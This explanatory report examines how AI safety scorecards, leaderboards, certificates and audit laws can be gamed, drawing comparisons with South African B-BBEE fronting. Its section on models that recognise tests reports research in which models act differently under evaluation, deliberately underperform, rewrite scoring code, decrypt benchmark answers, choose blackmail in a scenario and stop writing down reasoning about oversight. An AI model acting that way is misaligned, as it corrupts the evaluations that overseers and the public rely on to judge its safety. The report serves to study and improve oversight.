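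The Future of Life Institute also suggests on its web page how companies could improve their future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of the suggestions would take much more than that, such as Anthropic restoring its earlier commitments to pause, or OpenAI stopping its leaders from overruling their safety advisers. Others would be easy to satisfy on paper. The institute advises Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai each to publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy, and a law firm could draft both without anyone at the company changing how they work.

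The institute aims to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", so it makes sense to publish the advice. Letting reviewers choose their own weights gives some of the protection against gaming that secret weights would, and an expert can give no credit to a document with no substance. But readers can't tell exactly why a score changed.

SaferAI's fixed criteria make its scores easier to explain but also easier to target. A company that adopted the best existing commitment in any framework on every criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median, and could copy much of the text from its competitors. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is, and that ratings may encourage companies to make promises for the sake of their reputation. They assessed only frameworks because these are formal commitments,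 and because counting every document would favour large companies that publish more. Copying commitments has become riskier because a Californian law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework.

Tests are harder to satisfy with paperwork, but a company can still prepare for the particular attacks they use. FAR.AI kept some of its attacks secret. It also warns that passing doesn't certify a model as secure, because an expert attacker could find weaknesses that FAR.AI's automated tool missed.

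### How independent the raters are

These raters don't depend on fees from the companies, but all have interests of their own. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute itself, that calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. This indicator and the one for answering the survey are two of the ten for information sharing, and both concern cooperation with the institute's own projects.

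The reviewers aren't neutral either. One runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and another has called the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous". The institute says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and they worked unpaid. Harsh reviewers would lower every company's grade without necessarily changing the ranking, but reviewers who favoured companies that share their outlook could change it. One indicator measures whether leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. Somebody who thinks those risks are exaggerated would say this rewards agreement rather than safety. The institute could reply that a company whose leaders dismiss a danger is unlikely to prepare for it.

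Donors may also influence the grades. Elon Musk, who later founded xAI, gave the institute $10 million in 2015, but xAI's F shows no sign of favouritism.

SaferAI has a more direct conflict of interest. It helped write the safety framework of G42, an Emirati technology company, and then ranked that framework third of 12, ahead of Google's and Meta's. South African verification agencies are not allowed to verify firms they also advise. SaferAI disclosed its role, and the high score doesn't necessarily reflect favouritism, because advisers who know the criteria can write a document that meets them. If that is what happened, the score is evidence of how much good drafting can raise a rating.

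Other ties are weaker. A lead researcher on the Transparency Index took a job at Google in October 2025. His colleagues say the scores were final by then, and one of them reviewed his work independently. FAR.AI has helped AI developers test and improve their safeguards, so it may have working relationships with companies on its leaderboard.

Researchers have tested the ESG rater KLD for favouritism, but nobody can do the same for the reviewers of the AI Safety Index, because the Future of Life Institute publishes only their average grades. Confidentiality may help reviewers be frank about companies that employ their former students or fund research in their field. The institute could still publish the range of grades in each domain without names, which would show how often seven experts looking at the same evidence disagree.

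## Safety on paper and performance on tests at AI companies

Much of what is known about fronting in South Africa comes from investigators and judges who could examine a company's records. AI safety scorecards have no such investigators, so the public would learn of an inflated grade only if an employee, a journalist or a researcher noticed it. A shortage of proven cases would therefore be weak evidence that companies rarely inflate their grades. The clearest evidence of AI companies gaming a score comes from a leaderboard that measures how much people like a chatbot's answers, not from a safety scorecard.

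| Form of gaming | Counterpart at an AI company | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fronting | A safety body or whistleblower policy that can't restrain the people in charge | Criticism from the AI Safety Index's reviewers, about powers and contracts rather than intent |
| Box-ticking | A safety framework without measurable limits | Visible in published frameworks |
| Showing only the best result | Testing many versions of a model in private and publishing one score | Measured on a chatbot leaderboard, possible on safety tests |
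| Coaching | Training a model on material like the test | An experiment measured the benefit, not how many companies do it |

### Safety bodies without a veto

A fronting company puts people in important positions and gives them no power. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leaders on the dangers of new models and whether the safeguards are good enough. The leaders can override the group, and the Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove that ability. The institute also found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without executives' agreement.

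Neither arrangement amounts to a front. A shareholder is supposed to have a vote, but an advisory group is only supposed to advise, and most companies let the chief executive overrule advisers. The comparison would be fairer if a company falsely told the public that the group had a veto, or kept it from seeing test results, like the operations director who is never invited to operations meetings. To judge the group's influence, an outsider would need to know how often it had objected to a release and what the leaders did next. A group that objected five times and got its way four times has real influence even without a veto. The outsider would also need to know when the group sees each model, because a veto gives it no influence if it sees the model only after release.

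Meta's whistleblower policy comes closer to being a front. The policy is reasonable, but Meta enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a critic, and the institute also refers to "other suppression of dissent". The policy and the agreement may not contradict each other, since a company can welcome internal complaints and still forbid public ones. But an employee deciding whether to speak up will probably pay more attention to what happened to the last critic than to the policy's wording, so a grader who read only the policy would overrate the protection it gives.

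The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. A company that lacks such a team and doesn't pretend to have one loses points, while one with a powerless team could earn some unless reviewers check what the team is allowed to do.

### Pledges that companies rewrote

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to unilaterally pause development if their systems approached certain danger limits, according to the institute. Anthropic did so in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Axios took the institute's findings to mean that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had anything durable to replace it. Stuart Russell, one of the Index's reviewers, accused companies of planning to release systems even when doing so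 is demonstrably unsafe.

Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. The argument for this is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones take the lead and the public may be no safer. A conditional pledge that a company will keep is also more useful than an unconditional one that it will abandon. But if four companies each promise to pause only when the other three do, all four can keep their promises without ever pausing. The company making the pledge also usually decides whether the condition has been met.

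Openly rewriting a pledge is not gaming, because anyone who reads the new text can see that it is weaker. Any gaming would have happened earlier. Suppose a company promises to pause at a danger limit that its models will not reach for three years. The promise requires nothing of the company during that time but earns credit in every scorecard. When the limit gets close, the company rewrites the promise. It has not broken its word, but graders who gave it full marks overrated it for three years. Graders who saw a 40% chance of the company keeping the promise should have given it about 40% of the marks. Whether the company was gaming the score depends on whether it ever meant to pause, which outsiders can rarely establish.

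A company can also weaken a pledge without getting a lower grade. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose over the year in which it weakened its pledge to pause. Improvements elsewhere in the framework may have made up for this, since the institute praises its detail and its commitments to outside audits. Somebody who cares mainly about the pause would reasonably think the grade should have fallen.

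Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies also reversed their bans on military uses of their models. This was again a change of policy rather than a way to raise a score.

Companies can also deliver less than they promise. On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of Altman's pledge, although they plausibly satisfy a separate White House accord. One of the assessors is Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an arrangement in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". This is a first phase,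 so fuller access may follow. But a scorecard that recorded only whether a company has embedded evaluators would give OpenAI the same credit for this pilot as for fulfilling the whole pledge.

### Frameworks without measurable limits

As legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks. The institute complains that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. A threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a company promises to act, such as by adding safeguards or holding back a release.

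Suppose a company promises in its framework to strengthen safeguards once a model gives "significant help" to a novice trying to make a weapon. The company runs a harmless version of the task with 120 novices, half of them using the model. Twelve of the 60 with the model succeed, compared with six of the 60 without it. The model seems to have doubled the success rate, but a gap this size could easily be luck. The company can call the help significant or insignificant and still comply with the framework. If the framework had set the limit at a 15% success rate for people using the model, the 20% result would have required the company to strengthen its safeguards.

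Companies have legitimate reasons to avoid numerical thresholds. Nobody has much experience measuring these dangers, and a company that picks a figure too early may be stuck with a bad one. To stay below a numerical threshold, a company could also recruit less able novices for the test or give them less time, much as a South African firm might delay an invoice to keep its revenue under R10 million. A measurable threshold therefore needs a fixed test.

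Precise thresholds also do no good if crossing them has no consequences. The institute found that xAI's thresholds are "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connects a breach to the decision to release a model. This is the clearest case of box-ticking among the nine companies, because xAI has published real thresholds that it can ignore. Having them did little for its rating, since its overall grade was an F.

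### Publishing the best of many tries

Arena, known until recently as Chatbot Arena, is the public leaderboard that the Future of Life Institute uses to help choose which companies to grade. Visitors compare two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one, and Arena turns the votes into scores. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of their contests, excluding ties.

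*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could privately test unreleased versions of their models on Arena and did not have to publish the scores. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard between January and March, while academic laboratories had none.

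Singh and colleagues entered the same model on Arena twice, under different names, to see how much a developer could gain by showing only its best result. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, a gap in which models from four other companies or laboratories could fit on the leaderboard. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way, so chance alone could explain the 17-point difference. With that margin, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

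The gain is larger when versions of a model differ, as they usually do. The researchers entered two versions of a bigger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference between the versions, and it is sensible for a developer to release the one that people prefer. The developer games the leaderboard only to the extent that it keeps the part of the best score that came from luck and hides the other versions' scores. The size of the total gain is unclear from Singh and colleagues' simulations, because their paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

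Arena's organisers disputed the study and invited all developers to submit more models for testing. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard and began the investigation when it thought Arena was showing one of them too rarely. The researchers disclosed this, and the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their motives.

Developers can also prepare for Arena by training on its questions. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of questions that ranks models almost exactly as Arena does. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons with no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mixture, but it improved little on other tasks, as one would expect from coaching. The experiment doesn't show that any company trained its models this way. Arena's data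 were also unevenly shared. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received under a third.

The method used to gain a higher place on Arena would also work on safety tests, although a company's place on Arena does not affect its safety grade. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of dangerous requests. If its developer tested 27 equally safe versions on 500 requests each and published only the best result, the rate would appear to be about 3%. The public would have no way of knowing about the other 26 versions. Arena also did not guarantee that customers could use the version on the leaderboard, and a safety score for a version that nobody uses would be worse than no score.

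### Safety scores that rise with capability

A company can improve its safety scores without hiding results or doing any safety work. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, with measures of general ability across dozens of models. Many safety scores correlated highly with general knowledge and reasoning, and with the computing power used in training. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

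Suppose models have typically gained 8 points on a safety benchmark for every 10 they gained on a test of general ability. A new model gains 20 points on the ability test and 15 on the safety benchmark. Its developer can truthfully announce a 15-point improvement in safety, but we would expect 16 points from the gain in ability alone.

A model that knows more is still safer for users in one respect, because it will give fewer false answers. But the score doesn't measure the developer's safety work, and a more able model may also be better at hacking, which a benchmark of false answers would miss. It would be fairer to compare models of similar ability. The study predates all of today's models, so its correlations may have changed. Some newer tests clearly measure something other than ability. In FAR.AI's, for example, the safeguards of leading models differed widely in strength.

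### Models that recognise tests

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can search that text for remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment" (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the head of Apollo Research recalls first seeing unprompted remarks of this kind in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, in perhaps 1–2% of cases. They were much more common in OpenAI's o3.

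In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, an article on OpenAI's research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied how o3 came to reason about tests and graders. They looked at a stage of training that rewarded the model for success at difficult tasks, before it had any safety training. During this stage, the share of alignment tests that o3 identified as tests in its reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. The model also wrote more about graders, hidden checks and monitoring in general. In at least one test, the length of its reasoning hardly changed, so writing more overall does not explain the increase.

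Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

If models behave better when they recognise a test, their safety scores will be too high. Some evidence suggests that they do. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher who writes as peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but dishonest shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

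Anthropic has tried making a model less able to recognise tests. It suppressed an internal signal that distinguishes tests from conversations, according to a passage from one of its system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models) reproduced on Ivanov's LessWrong page. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately but stayed below that of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite at OpenAI, where all six models they studied did worse in tests than in comparable situations in real use. They looked at long tasks in which a model working as an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for made it do much better if the explanation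 was right and much worse if it was wrong. An agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may ignore a warning it should have obeyed.

Google DeepMind's researchers saw something similar in Gemini, according to Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*. When Gemini treated an artificial scenario as a puzzle in its reasoning, it took more unethical actions. In one case, it described blackmail as the puzzle's solution.

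Recognising a test can therefore raise or lower a model's safety score, which makes the effect hard to correct for. In 43% of the automated behavioural tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs that recognising a test had shaped a particular choice, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which quotes these figures from the model's system card, criticises the card for giving little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

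Models can also score too low on purpose. In one test Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe, o3 learned that a high score on a set of questions would block its release. Its reasoning about being tested increased during training under this rule, but not under the reverse rule, where a low score would block release. The o3 version OpenAI released deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% at the end of the earlier training stage. This is a problem for safety frameworks because many of their thresholds depend on a model showing the most it can do.

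A lack of written reasoning about oversight isn't reassuring either. In a test that tempted o3 to falsify records, the share of samples with reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% at the earlier training stage to 2.7% at release, and the share with misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned not to write down that it was thinking about oversight.

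### A model's gaming and a company's

Carmakers' engineers deliberately wrote software that cut emissions only during tests. OpenAI's o3 learned to look out for tests without being instructed to, through training that rewarded success. This behavior is a problem for OpenAI, which needs accurate results to decide whether a model is safe to release.

Developers have also published embarrassing examples of their own. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model sometimes identified the test it was taking as BrowseComp, which involves finding obscure information on the web, and decrypted the answers. NIST, the American government's standards institute, describes cases in which other testers found models rewriting the scoring code or looking up benchmark answers online. These scores rose without a matching rise in quality, but no company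 had decided to raise them.

An inflated score misleads customers who rely on it, whether or not the company inflated it on purpose. The remedy depends on intent, though, because penalties can deter cheating but will not make a test more realistic.

A company becomes responsible once it knows about the problem and publishes the score without a warning, just as Rooikrans would be gaming its rating if it noticed a double-counted invoice and kept quiet. An AI company would also be gaming the score if it trained a model on close copies of a scorecard's tests so that the model would recognise them. Training a model not to mention tests in its reasoning would be harder to judge. The company might sincerely want to remove the habit, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training against it directly may only make it harder to detect.

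OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes three kinds of check the company uses: fixed tests, monitoring of models during training and use, and audits that search for bad behaviour. Outside graders can run their own tests on a released model, but they can't watch its training or read its conversations with customers. Hsu and Arnesen could compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use because they worked at the company that held both sets of records.

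## Certificates and outside audits for AI companies

AI companies can't opt out of a safety scorecard, because the graders decide whom to grade. To get a certificate, a company applies, usually pays the assessor, and passes or fails against a written standard. Anyone can read xAI's F on the AI Safety Index, but outsiders can't tell a company that failed a certificate assessment from one that never applied.

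These were the main schemes in late 2026:

| Scheme | What it assesses | Who picks and pays the assessor | Who approves the assessor | What the assessor sees | If the company fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages AI | The company | A national accreditation body | Documents, records and staff | It gets no certificate, or loses the one it has |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A product | The company, which often assesses itself | A national authority | Technical documents, plus data and models if needed | It may not sell the product in the EU |
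| EU code of practice | A general-purpose model | The company | Nobody | Varies by contract | No automatic penalty |
| California's SB 813 | An AI system's risks and controls | The company | A state agency, under rules due by 2028 | The law doesn't specify | No automatic penalty |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent | The company | AIUC, the firm behind the scheme | Code, settings, logs and the agent's response to attacks | It gets no certificate, and no insurance that depends on one |

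An AI company in any of these schemes has the same reason to look for a lenient assessor as Rooikrans has when it hires a verification agency.

### A certificate for how a company manages AI

ISO and IEC, two standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The standard requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. The think tank CEPA lists Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the companies that hold the certificate, which it calls AI's "first global trust mark". CEPA adds that the certificate does not guarantee accurate answers from ChatGPT or prevent people from misusing Claude.

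The standard leaves the most important choices to the company. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, points out that a business sets its own AI policy and objectives, such as "fairness", and then must follow procedures to meet them. If Rooikrans wanted to buy a customer-service chatbot, a supplier could define fairness as answering men and women equally fast, monitor that carefully and earn its certificate honestly. Rooikrans still wouldn't know whether the chatbot gives women worse advice. Studies of ISO 14001, the environmental standard, found a similar gap between holding a certificate and changing daily work.

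Buyers also need to check what a certificate covers. The one AWS announced in November 2024 covered four named services. Anthropic (2025) described its own as covering its AI management system, and IBM obtained one for its Granite models.

Private certification bodies, not ISO, do the audits, and national accreditation bodies approve the certifiers. For example, Anthropic was certified by Schellman, an American firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. A standard for the certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, came out only in July 2025, after Anthropic and AWS had their certificates. BSI (2025), the British standards body, said the new standard would protect against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI counted hundreds of British firms offering AI assurance, many of them AI developers. It also sells certification, so it gains if customers insist on accredited certifiers.

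India's accreditation board, NABCB, lists many of the rules in a checklist for certifiers, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). A certifier may not advise a client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and may not carry out the client's internal audits under another name. Staff who have advised a client should normally wait two years before auditing it, compared with four under the South African rules. Every auditor must know something about AI, and the team as a whole must be able to trace a serious incident to the part of the management system that failed. The certifier keeps the power to refuse, suspend or withdraw a certificate. As in South Africa, the rule on a certifier's finances sets no limit on how much of its income may come from one client.

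Certificates also go out of date quickly. AWS passed its first follow-up audit a year after it announced its certificate. A year between audits may be short enough for checking a company's procedures, but an AI company can release several new models in that time.

### The Delve allegations

Information security has a longer history of certification than AI, and a recent dispute in that field shows what could go wrong with AI certificates. In March 2026 an anonymous blogger, deepdelver, published *Delve*, which accused a start-up of the same name of selling fake compliance. The start-up sells software that helps companies obtain ISO 27001 certificates, for managing information security, and SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant assesses a company's controls over customer data. According to the blogger, it hosted "trust pages" for its clients that listed security measures nobody had put in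 place.

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the other main accusations, that Delve fabricated evidence and sent customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* adds the accusation that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions in advance, and reports that Delve has left Y Combinator, the start-up programme that backed it. Captain Compliance sells compliance services, so it has a commercial interest in the story.

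Delve disputes the claims and, according to Inc., says the audit reports looked alike because the industry uses standard templates. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of identical wording, since honest audit reports share a lot of text. It would not explain a conclusion written before the auditor saw any evidence, or a report of a security measure the client never had. The dates on draft reports and the clients' own records could show whether either happened. Several clients, including the AI companies Lovable and 11x, have said they are moving to Delve's rivals, but that proves little, because a company might leave just to protect its reputation.

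If the allegations are true, some of the buyers in this case of certificate-selling were also victims. A South African firm that pays for an unearned B-BBEE level knows it is unearned, but some of Delve's clients may have believed their certificates were sound. IANS warns that companies that relied on the certificates may still be liable.

One of the accreditation rules on NABCB's list is directly relevant to this business model. If a consultancy implies that certification would be easier, faster or cheaper with a particular certifier, that certifier must act to correct the claim. But the rule binds only accredited certifiers, and Delve's accusers say the company used unaccredited firms overseas. Customers can avoid such firms by looking up a certifier's accreditation, but that check would not help if an accredited certifier had accepted fabricated evidence.

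### Assessment under European rules

The EU AI Act requires companies to show that "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, meet its standards before they go on sale. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the company does this "conformity assessment" itself. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, known as a notified body, and products such as medical devices go through the checks that already apply to them.

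The EU has postponed these obligations for high-risk systems until 2027 and 2028. CEPA reports that the European standards bodies published the first supporting standard, on quality controls, in July 2026. Once the European Commission formally recognises it, companies that follow the standard will be presumed to meet the matching requirements. A company that assesses itself will then be much like the South African micro enterprise with its affidavit, although authorities can investigate and fine it if its declaration is false.

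Makers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, can sign a voluntary code of practice, which gives them a similar presumption. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, including after release, unless they can't find any. The exception is realistic, because only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on this kind of evaluation. But a company that would rather avoid outsiders has little reason to search hard. According to the paper, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed as of January 2026.

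### Audit laws in California and Connecticut

American states have begun to license private assessors. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) defines an independent verification organisation (IVO) as a licensed, expert-led body that impartially assesses whether an AI system meets set criteria. It warns that a badly designed scheme could serve the industry it checks.

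California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, after lawmakers had weakened it twice. Under the original 2025 proposal, certification could have given a developer a defence in court, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A later version, analysed by a California State Assembly committee in July 2026, would have created a commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards. The final law includes neither the defence nor the commission. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), as the source of the bill.

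The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how to approve IVOs and when to suspend them. Companies don't have to hire an IVO. An IVO may charge the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

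Dropping the legal defence probably made the scheme harder to abuse, because a certificate that blocked lawsuits would have given AI companies a strong reason to seek out a lenient IVO. Dropping the defence also gave companies less reason to apply.

SB 813 does little to stop a company from showing only its best result. Each IVO must report every year on its methods, governance and funding, but it doesn't have to list the companies it assessed or the results.

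A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by 2029. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that only registered auditors will then be able to sell audits of compliance with state law. Anyone will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Lawmakers weakened this bill too. Earlier versions barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the client can apply once the audit is finished.

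Connecticut probably enacted a law like SB 813 before California did. According to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), Connecticut's governor signed HB 5222 in June, creating a pilot programme in which IVOs assess AI systems against safety objectives set by the state. The press release *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the senator who wrote SB 813, calls SB 813 the first law of its kind in the nation.

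*Closing the AI Trust Gap* supports certification because laws take a long time to write, and certificates can give buyers some information in the meantime. It proposes several tiers, and the lowest would rely on evidence that many responsible companies already produce. Easy entry would attract applicants, but a buyer who saw only the word "certified" might credit a bottom-tier company with much more than it had shown.

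### Insurance as a reason to be strict

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wants assessors to bear the financial cost of their mistakes. Fortune (2025) reported that the company launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including an Anthropic co-founder, to combine insurance, audits and certification. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks rather than just answer questions.

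The assessment examines the product more closely than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does. Sensiba, an authorised audit firm, says auditors review an agent's working code, settings and logs, and the agent must be tested with thousands of hostile prompts before it gets a certificate. LRQA, another assessment firm, says the simulated attacks are repeated every quarter. Both firms are promoting services they sell. The voice company ElevenLabs was the first to get insurance for its agents on the basis of a certificate, after more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*.

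The cybersecurity specialist Zeltser objects that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Outside auditors only collect evidence and write reports. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that a bad certificate would cost them money, because they would have to pay the claims.

The strength of that reply depends on how much of each claim AIUC pays itself. Suppose a client with a doubtful agent would bring in $60,000 a year, and insuring the agent adds a 4% chance of a $2 million claim. If AIUC pays the whole claim, its expected cost is $80,000, so it should turn the client away. If other insurers have agreed to cover three-quarters of every loss, AIUC's expected cost is only $20,000, and it can expect to gain $40,000 by certifying the agent. The other insurers would eventually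 notice and raise their prices, but only after some claims.

Insurance also gives AIUC no reason to care about harm that the policy doesn't cover. That may matter little for a voice agent that misquotes a price, but it matters far more for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because the damage could exceed any policy's limit.

### The case for competing private regulators

Hadfield and Clark have made the most developed argument for letting private firms compete to check AI companies. They call the idea regulatory markets, and it rests on five premises:

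1. AI rules lack technical detail. Canada fails a soft toy if its fabric catches fire within one second and the flame travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds. No AI law is as precise about what "fair" or "robust" means.
2. Industry standards bodies won't supply the detail, because they are writing procedures, as in ISO/IEC 42001, instead of performance limits.
3. Standards bodies shouldn't settle questions of values anyway. Everyone agrees that a riverboat's boiler should not explode, but people disagree about what makes an AI system fair, and standards bodies don't answer to voters.
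4. Governments should therefore choose the outcomes and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company buys the services of one.
5. Competition will push the private regulators to invent better and cheaper methods, including AI tools that do part of the checking.

The evidence on ISO/IEC 42001 supports the premise about standards bodies. The fourth premise is harder to accept, because a government that can't define fairness precisely enough for a law will also struggle to define it as an outcome for private regulators.

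AI companies might buy from the most lenient regulator, as drivers in New York tend to leave garages that fail their cars. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal, addresses this risk by having the government set public goals and oversee the results. A private regulator that let its clients miss those goals could lose its licence. Regulators could still compete on price and convenience, but not on how far they achieve the goals.

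This works only if the government can see the results. It could measure how often common failures happen, such as a chatbot giving dangerous instructions, but not how often rare disasters do. Suppose the government accepts a 1% chance per year of a serious accident at each company, and a lenient regulator lets the risk rise to 5%. If that regulator oversees four companies for five years, there is a 36% chance that none of them has an accident. For a regulator that holds the risk at 1%, the chance is 82%. A clean record would therefore be weak evidence that a regulator was strict, and the government would mostly learn that a regulator was lenient after an accident.

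Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, used a game-theory model to study how a government should pay private regulators. In the model, paying a bounty for each unsafe company caught works badly. Companies learn to behave just well enough to avoid being caught at their regulator's level of effort, so a regulator that invests in better methods catches nobody and earns nothing. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have detected, which requires someone else to find what they missed.

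California's SB 813 uses private firms, as Hadfield and Clark propose, but leaves out the public goals those firms would have to meet. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the law sets no level of safety that every IVO must enforce. Hadfield and Clark's answer to the leniency objection therefore does not apply to California's scheme. Connecticut's pilot is closer to their design because the state sets the objectives.

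### Proposals for deeper audits

Brundage and colleagues are less concerned with who licenses the auditor than with what the auditor gets to see. They want outsiders to check leading AI companies' safety claims using confidential information, and they describe four levels of assurance:

| Level | Time and access | What it can catch | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; mostly use of the model, with some confidential documents | Obvious dangers and glaring gaps in policy | Anything the company hides | $300,000–600,000 |
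| 2 | Months; some internal access to key systems, records and staff interviews | Careless practice and cherry-picked test results | Secret projects and skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years; full access to all models and decisions | Most concealment | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; also inspections of hardware and surprise visits | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

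They call the costs very uncertain. In January 2026 they judged that only Level 1 was achievable immediately, with Level 2 achievable by mid-2026. They recommend Level 1 for all frontier developers (those less than about a year behind the best models) and Level 2 soon for the leaders. Apollo Research's staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, which would be long enough for Level 2, but reaching that level also depends on what OpenAI lets them see.

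The audit should cover the whole company, because a true finding about one product can mislead. An auditor could accurately report that a company's public chatbot is well protected and never learn that staff use a stronger model with fewer safeguards. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with a narrow scope can mislead in the same way.

Brundage and colleagues name "opinion shopping" as a risk and propose standard contract terms to make it harder for a company to pick whichever auditor accepts the least access. Fees should not depend on results. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst. Lead auditors should hold no shares in the client, and people who move between auditors and AI companies should have a cooling-off period first. A company could correct factual errors in a draft, but the auditor would keep a record of the company's objections, which would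 at least make one-sided appeals visible.

Many of the best experts own shares in AI companies, which creates a problem that South African investigators would recognise. A firm without such conflicts could be lead auditor in name only while a conflicted subcontractor did the work. Brundage and colleagues call this a "front" and suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

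The small number of AI companies makes another common rule hard to apply. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. An auditor that charged every client the same would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%. The AI Safety Index covers only nine companies, so several of them would have to choose the same auditor. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors may need other kinds of work.

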